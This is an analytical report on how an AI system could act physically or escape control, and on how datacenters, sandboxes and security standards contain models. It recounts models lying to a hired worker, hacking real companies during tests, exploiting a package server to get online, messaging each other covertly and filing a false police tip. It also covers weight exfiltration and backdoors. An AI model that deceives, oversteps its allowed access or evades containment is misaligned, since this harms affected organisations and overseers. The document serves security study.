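Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI systems were changing minds on a large scale in the real world and found none. This is some reassurance about elections, which depend on what millions of people think, but less about loss of control, because a dangerous project might need only a few helpers. If one person in 100,000 would agree to help, a million conversations would turn up about ten. That rate is invented, and none of these experiments measured anything like it. Changing someone's mind about an economic policy or getting 21 pence for charity is poor evidence that a system could talk a person into a serious crime.

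### Hiring people and moving money

Paying people is often easier than persuading them. Freelancers, couriers and equipment suppliers take orders from strangers online every day, and most have no reason to ask who or what is placing the order. Karnofsky points out that an AI system could sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, with testers helping it use the site. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model came up with the lie that it had a vision impairment.

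Large groups will also act on text from far away. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an incident, in Dublin in 2024, in which AI-written material led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. The website advertising it was run from Pakistan, some 6,000 kilometers away. People ran the site and nobody seems to have intended a hoax, so the incident is weak evidence about what an AI system could organize by itself. It is better evidence that distance matters little, since the crowd would have been no larger if the website had been run from Dublin.

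Money also moves easily over a network. In 2016, hackers broke into the central bank of Bangladesh and sent payment orders for almost $1 billion from its account in New York. Banks stopped most of the payments, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where the thieves needed accomplices in Manila to withdraw it and launder much of it through casinos. Cryptocurrency has since made laundering easier, though someone buying a building or laboratory equipment may still have to pass an identity check.

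This channel has had little systematic testing compared with hacking and persuasion. Each step is an ordinary business task, and an AI agent with a bank account could do many of them. It is less clear how long the agent could keep a large operation going before a bank, a supplier or one of its own workers became suspicious.

### Operating robots

A system that could operate robots would need fewer people. Language models can already do high-level planning for robots, according to Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for the safety of robots and other physical AI. Turning a plan into movements is harder, and developers still have to adapt the models that do this to each task and robot body.

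Alt and colleagues also note that models trained on large amounts of robot data still fail at unfamiliar handling tasks. But some newer models do well in kitchens and bedrooms they have never seen. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software now limits robots more than hardware does. If so, better models could increase the capabilities of robots that people already own.

Delay matters more when controlling a robot than in any other channel. Some of a robot's control has to run in fast loops, as Alt and colleagues point out, and a model 10,000 kilometers away can't react in time to stop a robot from falling. But the robot can carry a small computer that keeps it upright while a distant model decides what it should do, so the model could run in almost any country. A person's safety then depends on their distance from the robot rather than from the datacenter.

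### Is physical work a bottleneck?

A common objection to the third premise is that data can't build anything. A weapon needs materials, equipment and somebody who can use them. Experiments take time, and faster thinking doesn't make bacteria grow faster. An AI system also depends on people to supply its electricity and replace its broken chips, so it would have reason not to harm them before robots could do that work. The newsletter Import AI (2026) similarly says that the arrival of self-sufficient AI "all depends on humanoid robots".

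Some arithmetic shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of physical work, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. The project then takes

9 ÷ 100 + 3 = 3.09 months,

which is only about four times faster than before. Hundreds of millions of extra thinkers could not reduce it below three months unless they found a way to shorten the physical work itself.

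There is also some historical support for this. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, far fewer than it could have.

There are several replies. One is that people can do the physical work without knowing what it is for, and commercial laboratories and factories already take orders online. Another is that the cult had enough people but lacked know-how, which an AI system could provide. For example, the cult used a strain of anthrax that was harmless to people. A third is that some attacks need no new equipment. An intruder in a power company's network uses switches already there, and armies are connecting more of their weapons to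 networks. Finally, the need for people to do physical work may be temporary, because companies are trying hard to build robots that can do it.

The first reply has a weakness, which is that helpers can talk. If each one had a 5% chance of giving the plan away, independently of the others, the chance of keeping it secret would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% with 20 helpers, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% with 100.

A plan that needs a few people's help might therefore stay secret, but one that needs a hidden industry probably wouldn't, unless most of the workers believed their work was ordinary.

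On balance, the physical bottleneck makes the third premise doubtful for a system that has to build its own industry, at least until robots improve. The bottleneck protects less against misuse, because the person misusing the model can do the physical work. Someone who asks a model for help with a pathogen can get the same answers from a datacenter on any continent.

### What physical presence adds

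Physical presence allows some things that a network connection does not. Somebody in a room can pick up a flask, cut a cable or use a machine that has no data link. They can notice a smell that no sensor records and react within milliseconds. They can also threaten people directly, and nobody can stop them by closing an account.

A datacenter next to a city has almost none of these abilities. Its servers can't move, so they can't physically reach people nearby any more easily than people in another country. The AI system might control some equipment on the site, such as cooling pumps or door locks, and it might influence the staff, but the same is true at a remote datacenter.

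A nearby datacenter would most plausibly be more dangerous if it directly controlled fast machines in the city, such as cars or delivery robots. Even then, moving it from 5 to 500 kilometers away would raise the shortest possible round trip for a signal from 0.05 to 5 milliseconds, which still allows up to 200 corrections a second. A datacenter 10,000 kilometers away would be too slow for much of this work, but the company could compensate by running more of the control software on the machines.

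Robots could make an AI system harder to stop, because some would keep running if they lost contact with the datacenter. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down a fleet might require sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes. How long that took would depend on where the robots were, not on where the datacenter was.

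## What disconnecting a system from networks achieves

An operator can stop an AI system from acting through a network by disconnecting it from that network. This isolation doesn't depend on distance. Moving a datacenter 1,000 kilometers away adds about 10 milliseconds to a message's round trip, but the message still arrives. Unplugging the datacenter's only outside cable stops all messages, even if the building is across the street from an office. An isolated system can also occupy more than one site. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of rules for protecting AI systems from the most capable states, allows an air-gapped network to span several distant sites, including an office in San Francisco.

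Developers often use a weaker form of isolation than an air gap, called a sandbox. This is a virtual computer whose settings limit what a model's code can reach. The physical machines that run it usually stay connected to the company's network, so a wrong setting can open a path to the internet.

Even an air gap can fail if people carry data across it. Around 2010, malicious software called Stuxnet wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, and the centrifuges stood in halls buried under concrete and earth in the desert. The software probably came in on a USB stick or a contractor's laptop.

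### The sealed facility

An old proposal for handling a dangerous AI system was to keep it in a sealed facility, where it could affect the world only by talking to a few highly trained and suspicious gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another part of the online supplement to their book. They agree that it is easy to stop an AI system from affecting the world, for example by encasing its computers in thick concrete and keeping everybody away. But that system would be useless, because it couldn't help anyone cure cancer or invent anything.

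People have to act on what a disconnected system tells them if it is to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system that can talk to only one person, Alice. To build a technology that no human could have invented, she would have to do many things she doesn't understand, and the system would then be acting on the physical world through her. They conclude that developers lose the safety of disconnection as soon as they let the system affect the world enough to be useful.

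Yudkowsky also thinks that a smart enough system could talk a gatekeeper into letting it out. He once won $20 by betting that he could do this himself while playing the AI in a private chat. He has reported winning three of five such games in total. A handful of games between people is weak evidence about AI systems, but the argument about Alice doesn't depend on it, because she could follow every rule and still build something harmful.

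The argument depends on the claim that people can't check what the system gives them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the system's inventions to a machine built by an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick us. How well the claim holds depends on what kind of output the system is allowed to produce.

### From silence to blueprints

Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly right about a system with no output at all. The buried computer could still disturb the electricity grid if it stayed plugged in, but it couldn't do anything specific to AI, and nobody would pay to run it.

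Suppose that the system may only answer yes or no. This can be useful, for instance for judging whether a scan shows a tumor or whether a compound is likely to be toxic. The system can't propose anything that the questioner hasn't already thought of. But a sequence of n answers can take 2ⁿ forms, so 20 answers are enough to pick one option out of

2²⁰ ≈ 1 million.

English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a few thousand well-chosen yes-or-no questions could extract a page of instructions. An operator would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as the form of the answers. The harm a wrong answer could do also depends on its use, from wasting a month of laboratory work on one compound to starting a war over a false missile warning.

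Mathematical proofs are a better counterexample to the claim that useful output can't be safe. A short, well-understood program can check a formal proof line by line. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether or not the author was honest. A hostile system could refuse to produce a proof, but it couldn't get a false theorem accepted unless the checker had a bug. The operator could run the checker inside the sealed facility and let out only the verdict, so nobody would read anything the system had written.

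Proofs are also useful outside mathematics. In 2009, researchers finished a proof that the code of seL4, a small operating-system core, does what its specification requires. A sealed system could do more work of this kind, but a proof covers only what is in the specification. Software for a drug pump might provably never exceed the maximum dose, yet the pump could still overdose a patient if someone set the maximum too high. Nobody knows how to express as a theorem the claim that a drug cures cancer and has no other effects.

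Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest when applied to designs for new technology. One objection is that people can test things they don't understand, but such tests are reliable only if the product wasn't designed to pass them. Doctors used general anesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because experience showed that patients slept and woke up again. Volkswagen, however, sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution while the test lasted. The deception went on for years, even though regulators understood diesel engines well. A system much more capable than its testers would find it easier to deceive them with a design that none of them understood.

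### Where the reply goes too far

Yudkowsky and Soares treat safety as something developers either have or lose, but a system that can act only through Alice can do much less than one with a network connection. Alice works at human speed, and she can refuse an instruction or ask a colleague about it. A system with internet access could hire a thousand people like her and break into computers at the same time.

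The system also couldn't escape through a conversation with her. Suppose its weights take up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes, and Alice copies them out by typing five characters per second. She would need

10¹² ÷ 5 = 2 × 10¹¹ seconds, or more than 6,000 years.

Disconnecting a datacenter from networks almost completely prevents an AI inside it from hacking outside systems or copying itself elsewhere, as long as nobody carries out a storage device. It does much less to prevent harm from persuasion or dangerous designs, because these can reach the outside world through the few people who use the system.

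Their argument is also about a system that is far smarter than people and hostile to them. If a system is only about as capable as its gatekeepers, they can check much more of its work. Misuse is a separate problem, because a sealed facility keeps strangers away from the model but doesn't stop an authorized user from asking it for help with a weapon.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second reply is that developers won't seal their systems anyway. A system that can read email and browse the web makes more money than one that can't, and a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one. Developers also train their models on internet-connected computers, they add, even when the models aren't supposed to have access, and in 2026 this turned out to matter at several companies.

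### Tests that should have been offline

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems during hacking tests that should have had no internet access. All the tests involved Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

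Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth, which dated from January. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its own cases in September.

| Model | What happened | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had tried to abort its task and been unable to |
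| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered a company with a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
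| Google's Gemini | Broke into three companies' systems | Stopped once it realized that they were real |

In a similar case, a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. A spokesperson confirmed this to Gold (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

For months, no one at Anthropic or Irregular noticed that the connection was open. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident in July. It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and still missed the January case. It later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Two of the affected organizations had not detected the intrusions when Anthropic contacted them. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, said she was taken aback that the developers hadn't monitored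 the tests in real time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, which it said arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

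The most worrying evidence came from rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with edits. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually attacked anyway, stopping only when the signs that they were real were unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

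Telling a model that it is offline is no substitute for disconnecting it. In these tests, the false statement may have made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the test. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

### One permitted channel

OpenAI's incident is stronger evidence about isolation, because nobody had left the internet connection open by mistake. OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The models could use the network only to install software packages, through an internal server that fetched them from the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet.

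They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as credentials, in OpenAI's own systems, but none of these actions improved their scores.

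OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how long a leak can last. Agents (copies of a model working on tasks) first got unintended internet access on May 26, during training. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but OpenAI didn't yet understand what it meant for containment. In early July the company rebuilt the package server for another reason and restarted its hacking tests, and within days the agents were online again. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to uncover what they were doing.

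Many of the agents were also supposed to work separately from each other, but they used the package server to leave each other messages, and those that had found a way online told the rest. An operator who wants to keep AI systems separate therefore has to check every service they share, including those with no outside connection.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It is creating more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access further, and it accepted that stricter controls would slow research while it fixed the flaws. Anthropic has moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger sandboxes, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site. Software now monitors for unexpected internet access and can block an action before it happens. Anthropic also requires outside testers to check a sandbox before they start and to tell the model where the network's boundaries are.

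None of the models in these incidents crossed an air gap. Their machines all had a physical route to the internet, and only software settings restricted access to it. Moving the machines to a desert would not have prevented the incidents. Disconnecting them from the internet would have protected Hugging Face and the other outside organizations, but OpenAI's models could still have broken into OpenAI's internal systems.

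### When the task needs the internet

Operators can't disconnect a system from the internet if its task requires live websites. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a hacking test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

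Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several milder cases that Anthropic reported in October from its evaluations and internal work. One model ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation. Another submitted a real government form, and Mythos 5 twice reached public data that normally costs money. Anthropic attributes most of this behavior to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

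In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18. The tip was written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person near the scene. The model's instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms, and Anthropic thinks it was writing sample content and didn't intend to deceive. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover it until September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

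Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact, but it still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the evaluations safer but less like ordinary use. The US government now requires AI companies to notify the people and organizations affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

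### A datacenter built for isolation

In August 2026 the research organization RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for a datacenter that would be isolated from the start. The datacenter would run finished models, not train or test them. The design is mainly meant to protect a model from the most advanced state attackers, who might want to steal it, tamper with it or read its users' requests. Many of the same barriers would make it harder for the model to reach the outside world.

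The design divides the datacenter into strictly separate parts, so that an attacker who gets into one does not automatically reach the others. One-way links called data diodes carry information between them. A typical data diode is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no hardware for sending data back, so data can't flow backward even if someone reprograms the computers on either side. A software firewall can't guarantee this, because a bug or a wrong setting can open it in both directions.

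A diode can't make inference completely safe, because requests have to go in and answers have to come out. RAND therefore also wants mathematical proofs that the rules for exchanging data between the parts work as specified. These are the same kind of proofs that a sealed AI system could usefully produce, and they have the same limit. They can show that the datacenter releases only permitted answers, but not that the answers are good advice.

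Engineers keep the software fixed and include only the features the site needs. This leaves attackers fewer flaws to exploit and no routine updates to tamper with. However, operators can't install a new model or a correction over the internet.

Limiting a datacenter's connectivity rules out much of what people now use AI agents for, because a model there couldn't freely browse the web, send email or work in a customer's computer systems. It could still analyze documents that someone sends in. Disconnecting OpenAI's test environment would have required a similar compromise. The company could have loaded an approved set of software packages in advance and removed the server's internet connection, but researchers would have had to wait whenever a task required a package outside that set.

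Serving more people also weakens the protection that a narrow output link gives. Suppose again that the weights take up one terabyte, and that each user receives 100 words per second at 6 bytes per word. A link just fast enough for 10 users carries 6,000 bytes per second, so an attacker who took it over completely would need

10¹² ÷ 6,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years,

to send out the weights. A link for a million users could carry them out in about 28 minutes. The operator of a small site would have years to notice the theft, while the operator of a large one would need to detect it almost immediately.

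RAND thinks organizations could build these datacenters today with proven technology, but it recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those users may accept a slower, less capable service in return for protection. Most commercial customers probably wouldn't, which supports the prediction by Yudkowsky and Soares that companies will keep connecting their systems. The design could work in a city or a desert, but in either place it requires strict limits on who can enter the building.

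## What physical access to a site gives an attacker

Even in the isolated datacenter that RAND designed, a person inside the building could get around network barriers by plugging in a storage drive, replacing a part or holding an antenna next to a machine. A break-in at a site hundreds of kilometers from the nearest town can still contribute to a catastrophe, because a stolen or corrupted model can do harm wherever someone runs it.

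### RAND's five security levels

Most published work on this threat builds on RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. Seven involve unauthorized physical access, from leaving an infected USB stick in a parking lot to a military takeover. Others use leaked signals, tampered equipment or bribed employees. RAND found real cases of most of the 38, mainly outside the AI industry.

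RAND also defined five security levels. Each includes all the measures of the levels below it and should stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical measures it adds at the datacenter |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The ordinary security of a cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guards, entry only with authorization, a log of visitors |
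| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, searches for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | More guards and sensors, a log of every entry, no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, regular inspection of equipment, most communication disabled in hardware |

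The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also disagreed more about physical attacks, leaked signals and recruitment than about ordinary hacking, which more attackers use and more researchers study.

### Stealing the weights

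A remote thief has to get into the machines that hold the weights and then send out a very large file before anyone stops it. Suppose the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, sending it takes

16 × 10¹² ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

The operator can install hardware that lets only 1 megabit per second leave the room. The same theft then takes

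16 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days.

An attacker with physical access to the machines can get around a limit on how fast data leaves over the network by copying the data to a drive. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and takes about 33 minutes to fill at 1 gigabyte per second. If the network limit is strict, carrying out the drive is thousands of times faster than sending the same data over the network, so the operator has to control physical access as carefully as network traffic.

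The limit also gives defenders less time than it seems to. According to RAND, most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a 185-day transfer may go unnoticed unless somebody is watching the outgoing data. A thief could also shrink the file by rounding the model's weights. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time to about 46 days, though the model would perform somewhat worse. The copy of a Mistral model that leaked in early 2024 was compressed by this kind of rounding.

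A limit of 1 megabit per second would also be far too strict for a public chatbot, though it might be enough for a company's own researchers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

Even so, weights are easier to protect than most secrets. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a summary of the threats by the think tank IAPS, calls them "uniquely defensible" because a file of several terabytes is hard to send out unnoticed and nobody can memorize it.

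The catastrophic risk from theft comes from how the thief uses the stolen model. A terrorist group could remove the safeguards and ask the model for help with a pathogen. A rival state might use it for AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses especially on this second case. It is written mainly for companies close to automating AI research, whose most valuable models may be ones they use internally and don't sell.

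### Tampering with a training run

An attacker who can change how a model learns may not need to steal it, because they could give it a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the model encounters a secret trigger. If power companies later used the model to write software, the attacker could trigger the backdoor from another continent and make the model insert weaknesses. A backdoor in a model that does AI research might spread to the models it helps to build.

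Physical access helps an attacker less with corrupting training data than with theft, because an attacker anywhere can publish corrupted data online. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of various sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Training a model to produce gibberish is much easier than training it to carry out subtle sabotage, but the attack required no access to the developer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for holding all outside data in a physically separate area until software has screened it, but concedes that no known screening method is reliable against a sophisticated attacker.

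A saboteur inside the building could change the data after the screening, or interfere with the training machines. Ordinary faults might hide the damage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, notes that hardware at the largest sites fails every day and sometimes every hour. Some defective chips return wrong answers without any error message. A saboteur who only wanted to slow down a rival could imitate such faults, and the rival's engineers might spend months looking for a bug. Stuxnet delayed its discovery in a similar way, by showing the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged their centrifuges.

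### Altering the hardware

An attacker who gets a few minutes alone with a machine can plant a device that works for months. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives a distant attacker full control of the computer it is plugged into. Attackers posing as night janitors at the bank Sumitomo Mitsui in London installed devices that recorded typing on its computers, as part of an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

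Changes to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a component, are harder to find. Guo and Tomlinson describe a small processor on each server's main board that lets administrators restart the machine and update its firmware remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system, so someone who controls it can bypass most security software. Malicious firmware can remain even after the owner wipes the server and replaces its hard drive.

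The attacker can even trick staff into connecting outside equipment to an isolated network. RAND describes a method in which the attacker breaks an important service on the network and waits for engineers to make the connection in their hurry to fix it.

An attacker can alter hardware anywhere along the route from the factory to the datacenter. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the equipment on to the customers. IAPS lists cables, cooling systems and power systems among the things an attacker could tamper with before installation. A chip with a backdoor from the factory might defeat every other protection, and datacenters buy their chips from the same factories wherever they are built.

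Altered hardware could leak the keys that protect the weights, corrupt a training run or shut down on command in a crisis. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for chips that can detect physical tampering and that decrypt a model's weights only inside the chip. Chip designers need years to add such features, and the makers of today's commercial AI chips don't promise protection from an attacker with physical access to the chips.

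### Reading leaked signals

Computers give off faint radio waves and sounds. These signals and the computer's power use vary with the data it is processing, so an attacker who measures them can sometimes work out a secret. Security engineers call this a side-channel attack. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract a computer's decryption keys from outside the room.

The signals carry too little information to reveal a whole model. If an attacker could recover one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take about four minutes, while 2 terabytes of weights would take about 500,000 years. But a key can be enough to steal the model if the attacker already has an encrypted copy of the weights or can use the key to log in as an administrator. The theft could then lead to catastrophe in the same way as any other theft of weights.

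Some of these attacks require the attacker to be on site because radio signals lose about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires the racks that process the most sensitive models to have metal enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion. A receiver 1 meter from a shielded rack would therefore pick up roughly as much as a receiver 100 kilometers from an unshielded one.

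A company with good shielding can thus protect a machine room in a city center about as well as one in a desert. With weaker shielding, a few hundred meters of empty land would help, because guards would notice a van carrying antennas there sooner than a spy who rented the office next door. Signals can also travel out along power lines, so the standard requires equipment that smooths the power supply.

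Leaked signals can also carry data across an air gap. Researchers have made disconnected computers transmit data by using an internal cable as a radio antenna or by playing sounds too high for people to hear. Both methods require malicious software on the computer and a receiver nearby. The standard raises the possibility that an advanced AI model could vary its hardware's emissions to communicate secretly. Nobody has reported a model doing this, and it would need an accomplice or a hacked device within range. The shielding that keeps spies from listening would also block it.

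IAPS lists side-channel attacks among the threats the industry neglects. Today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against them, and outside researchers have trouble checking because the designs are secret.

### Recruiting insiders

Breaking into a guarded building is risky, and recruiting someone who already has access is often easier. RAND's list includes bribing employees, extorting them, and having a spy apply for a job. An employee with the right permissions could steal remotely, but one who is allowed into the machine room can do everything described above without having to get past the guards.

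A common defense is to require two people for anything sensitive. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would not let anyone be alone in a room that gives access to the protected network, and would require two people to approve any operation on the weights. How much this helps depends on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has a 1% chance of being willing to help an attacker, independently of the others.

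| People with access | Chance that at least one would help | Chance that at least two would help |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

Reducing the number of people with access from 100 to 20 makes the two-person rule much more effective. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unfeasible and unnecessary. The real danger could be lower than the table shows, since two corrupt employees would have to find each other and work the same shift. It could also be higher, since a state that had recruited one of them could then recruit the other.

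Companies also can't easily find out whom they can trust. The standard proposes a detailed questionnaire modeled on the one for US security clearances, and new checks every 13 months for people in the most sensitive jobs. But a private company can't search intelligence files, and the standard doesn't settle whether companies can vet people well enough without the government's help.

Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among the insiders at a datacenter because they work autonomously with access to its systems. A model trying to copy itself out of the datacenter could recruit an employee to help, just as a foreign government could recruit one to steal the model. Two-person rules and limits on outgoing data would hinder both. The first draft of the SL5 standard has no measures specifically for misaligned models, though some are expected to be added.

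### What the SL5 standard requires

The nonprofit SL5 Task Force published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. Staff from AI companies, datacenter operators and government security specialists contributed. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to, so the draft focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

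It assumes an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known. They spend years on the operation, have up to $1 billion, and can use access that their government has built up over decades. If all 1,000 worked for three years, the budget would be about $330,000 per person per year.

The draft's defense against this attacker adapts the US government's rules for rooms where people handle its most secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio waves. There are no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Anyone without the highest clearance, including a supplier's technician, needs an escort at all times.

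If an alarm goes off, guards must arrive within 5 minutes when protected material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes when it is in locked, approved containers. A room of running servers would presumably fall under the 5-minute rule. In 5 minutes, a burglar copying at 1 gigabyte per second would get 300 gigabytes, or 15% of a 2-terabyte file. Removing the drives would be quicker, so the operator also has to encrypt the drives and keep the keys elsewhere.

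The weights stay in what the draft calls a weight enclave, an isolated part of the network that runs only approved software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. A company may have several but can't link them directly, and any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

This could rule out training one model at several sites, at least as companies do it now, because machines that train together have to exchange large amounts of data, often many times a minute. The task force suggests a speculative alternative, in which sites train separately and send each other their updates once a day by courier. Thieves might then target the couriers, though they would need the encryption keys as well as the drives.

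Less sensitive parts of the protected network may connect over long distances. Each link needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, in case one has a flaw. The task force isn't sure this would stop a capable state. Different suppliers may also rely on the same mathematics. This concern became more pressing in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

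The draft says almost nothing about where to build. Its main remark is that layers of security outside the protected room, such as fences and controlled areas, should influence the choice of site. It sets no minimum distance from a city, a border or the nearest house. This makes sense for most of the threats it covers, because locks, shielding and escorts work the same way anywhere. Remoteness has some effect on the alarm rule, since a site an hour from the nearest police station would need enough guards of its own to deal with an armed break-in. But a remote site would also have more room for fences, and strangers would be easier to spot.

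### How secure the companies are

In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are broadly at SL3 in 2026.

Any such estimate is partly a guess, because companies reveal little about their security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of companies' safety claims, accepts Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2. It finds xAI's claim that it could stop a motivated attacker without a state's resources very implausible. If SL3 is about right for the leading companies, they can probably keep out criminal gangs but not a determined state. IAPS thinks the datacenters now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers either. Adding protection later will be harder, since a company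 can't easily put a continuous metal shield around a hall already full of servers.

Official standards are still at an early stage. The July 2026 NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson covers only the computing environment: how people and programs get access, how administrators manage the machines, and how the machines process and store data. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a separate initiative, so a company that followed it would still have little guidance on guards, locks or shielding.

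The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that NIST's guidance often ends up in government contracts. More detailed rules are on the way. The agenda of a July NIST workshop (2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on a version of the government's secure-room rules adapted to AI datacenters. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the United States to go further and start a national effort to reach SL5.

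### If most theft is remote

One objection to guards and shielded rooms is that they address a minor problem, because thieves seldom need to enter a building. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, of which almost 12% had some physical element. In known cases from the AI industry, nobody had to break into a datacenter. Meta's first Llama model spread online in 2023 after Meta had given researchers access to the weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets, copied material into notes on his work laptop and uploaded it to a personal account. In April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

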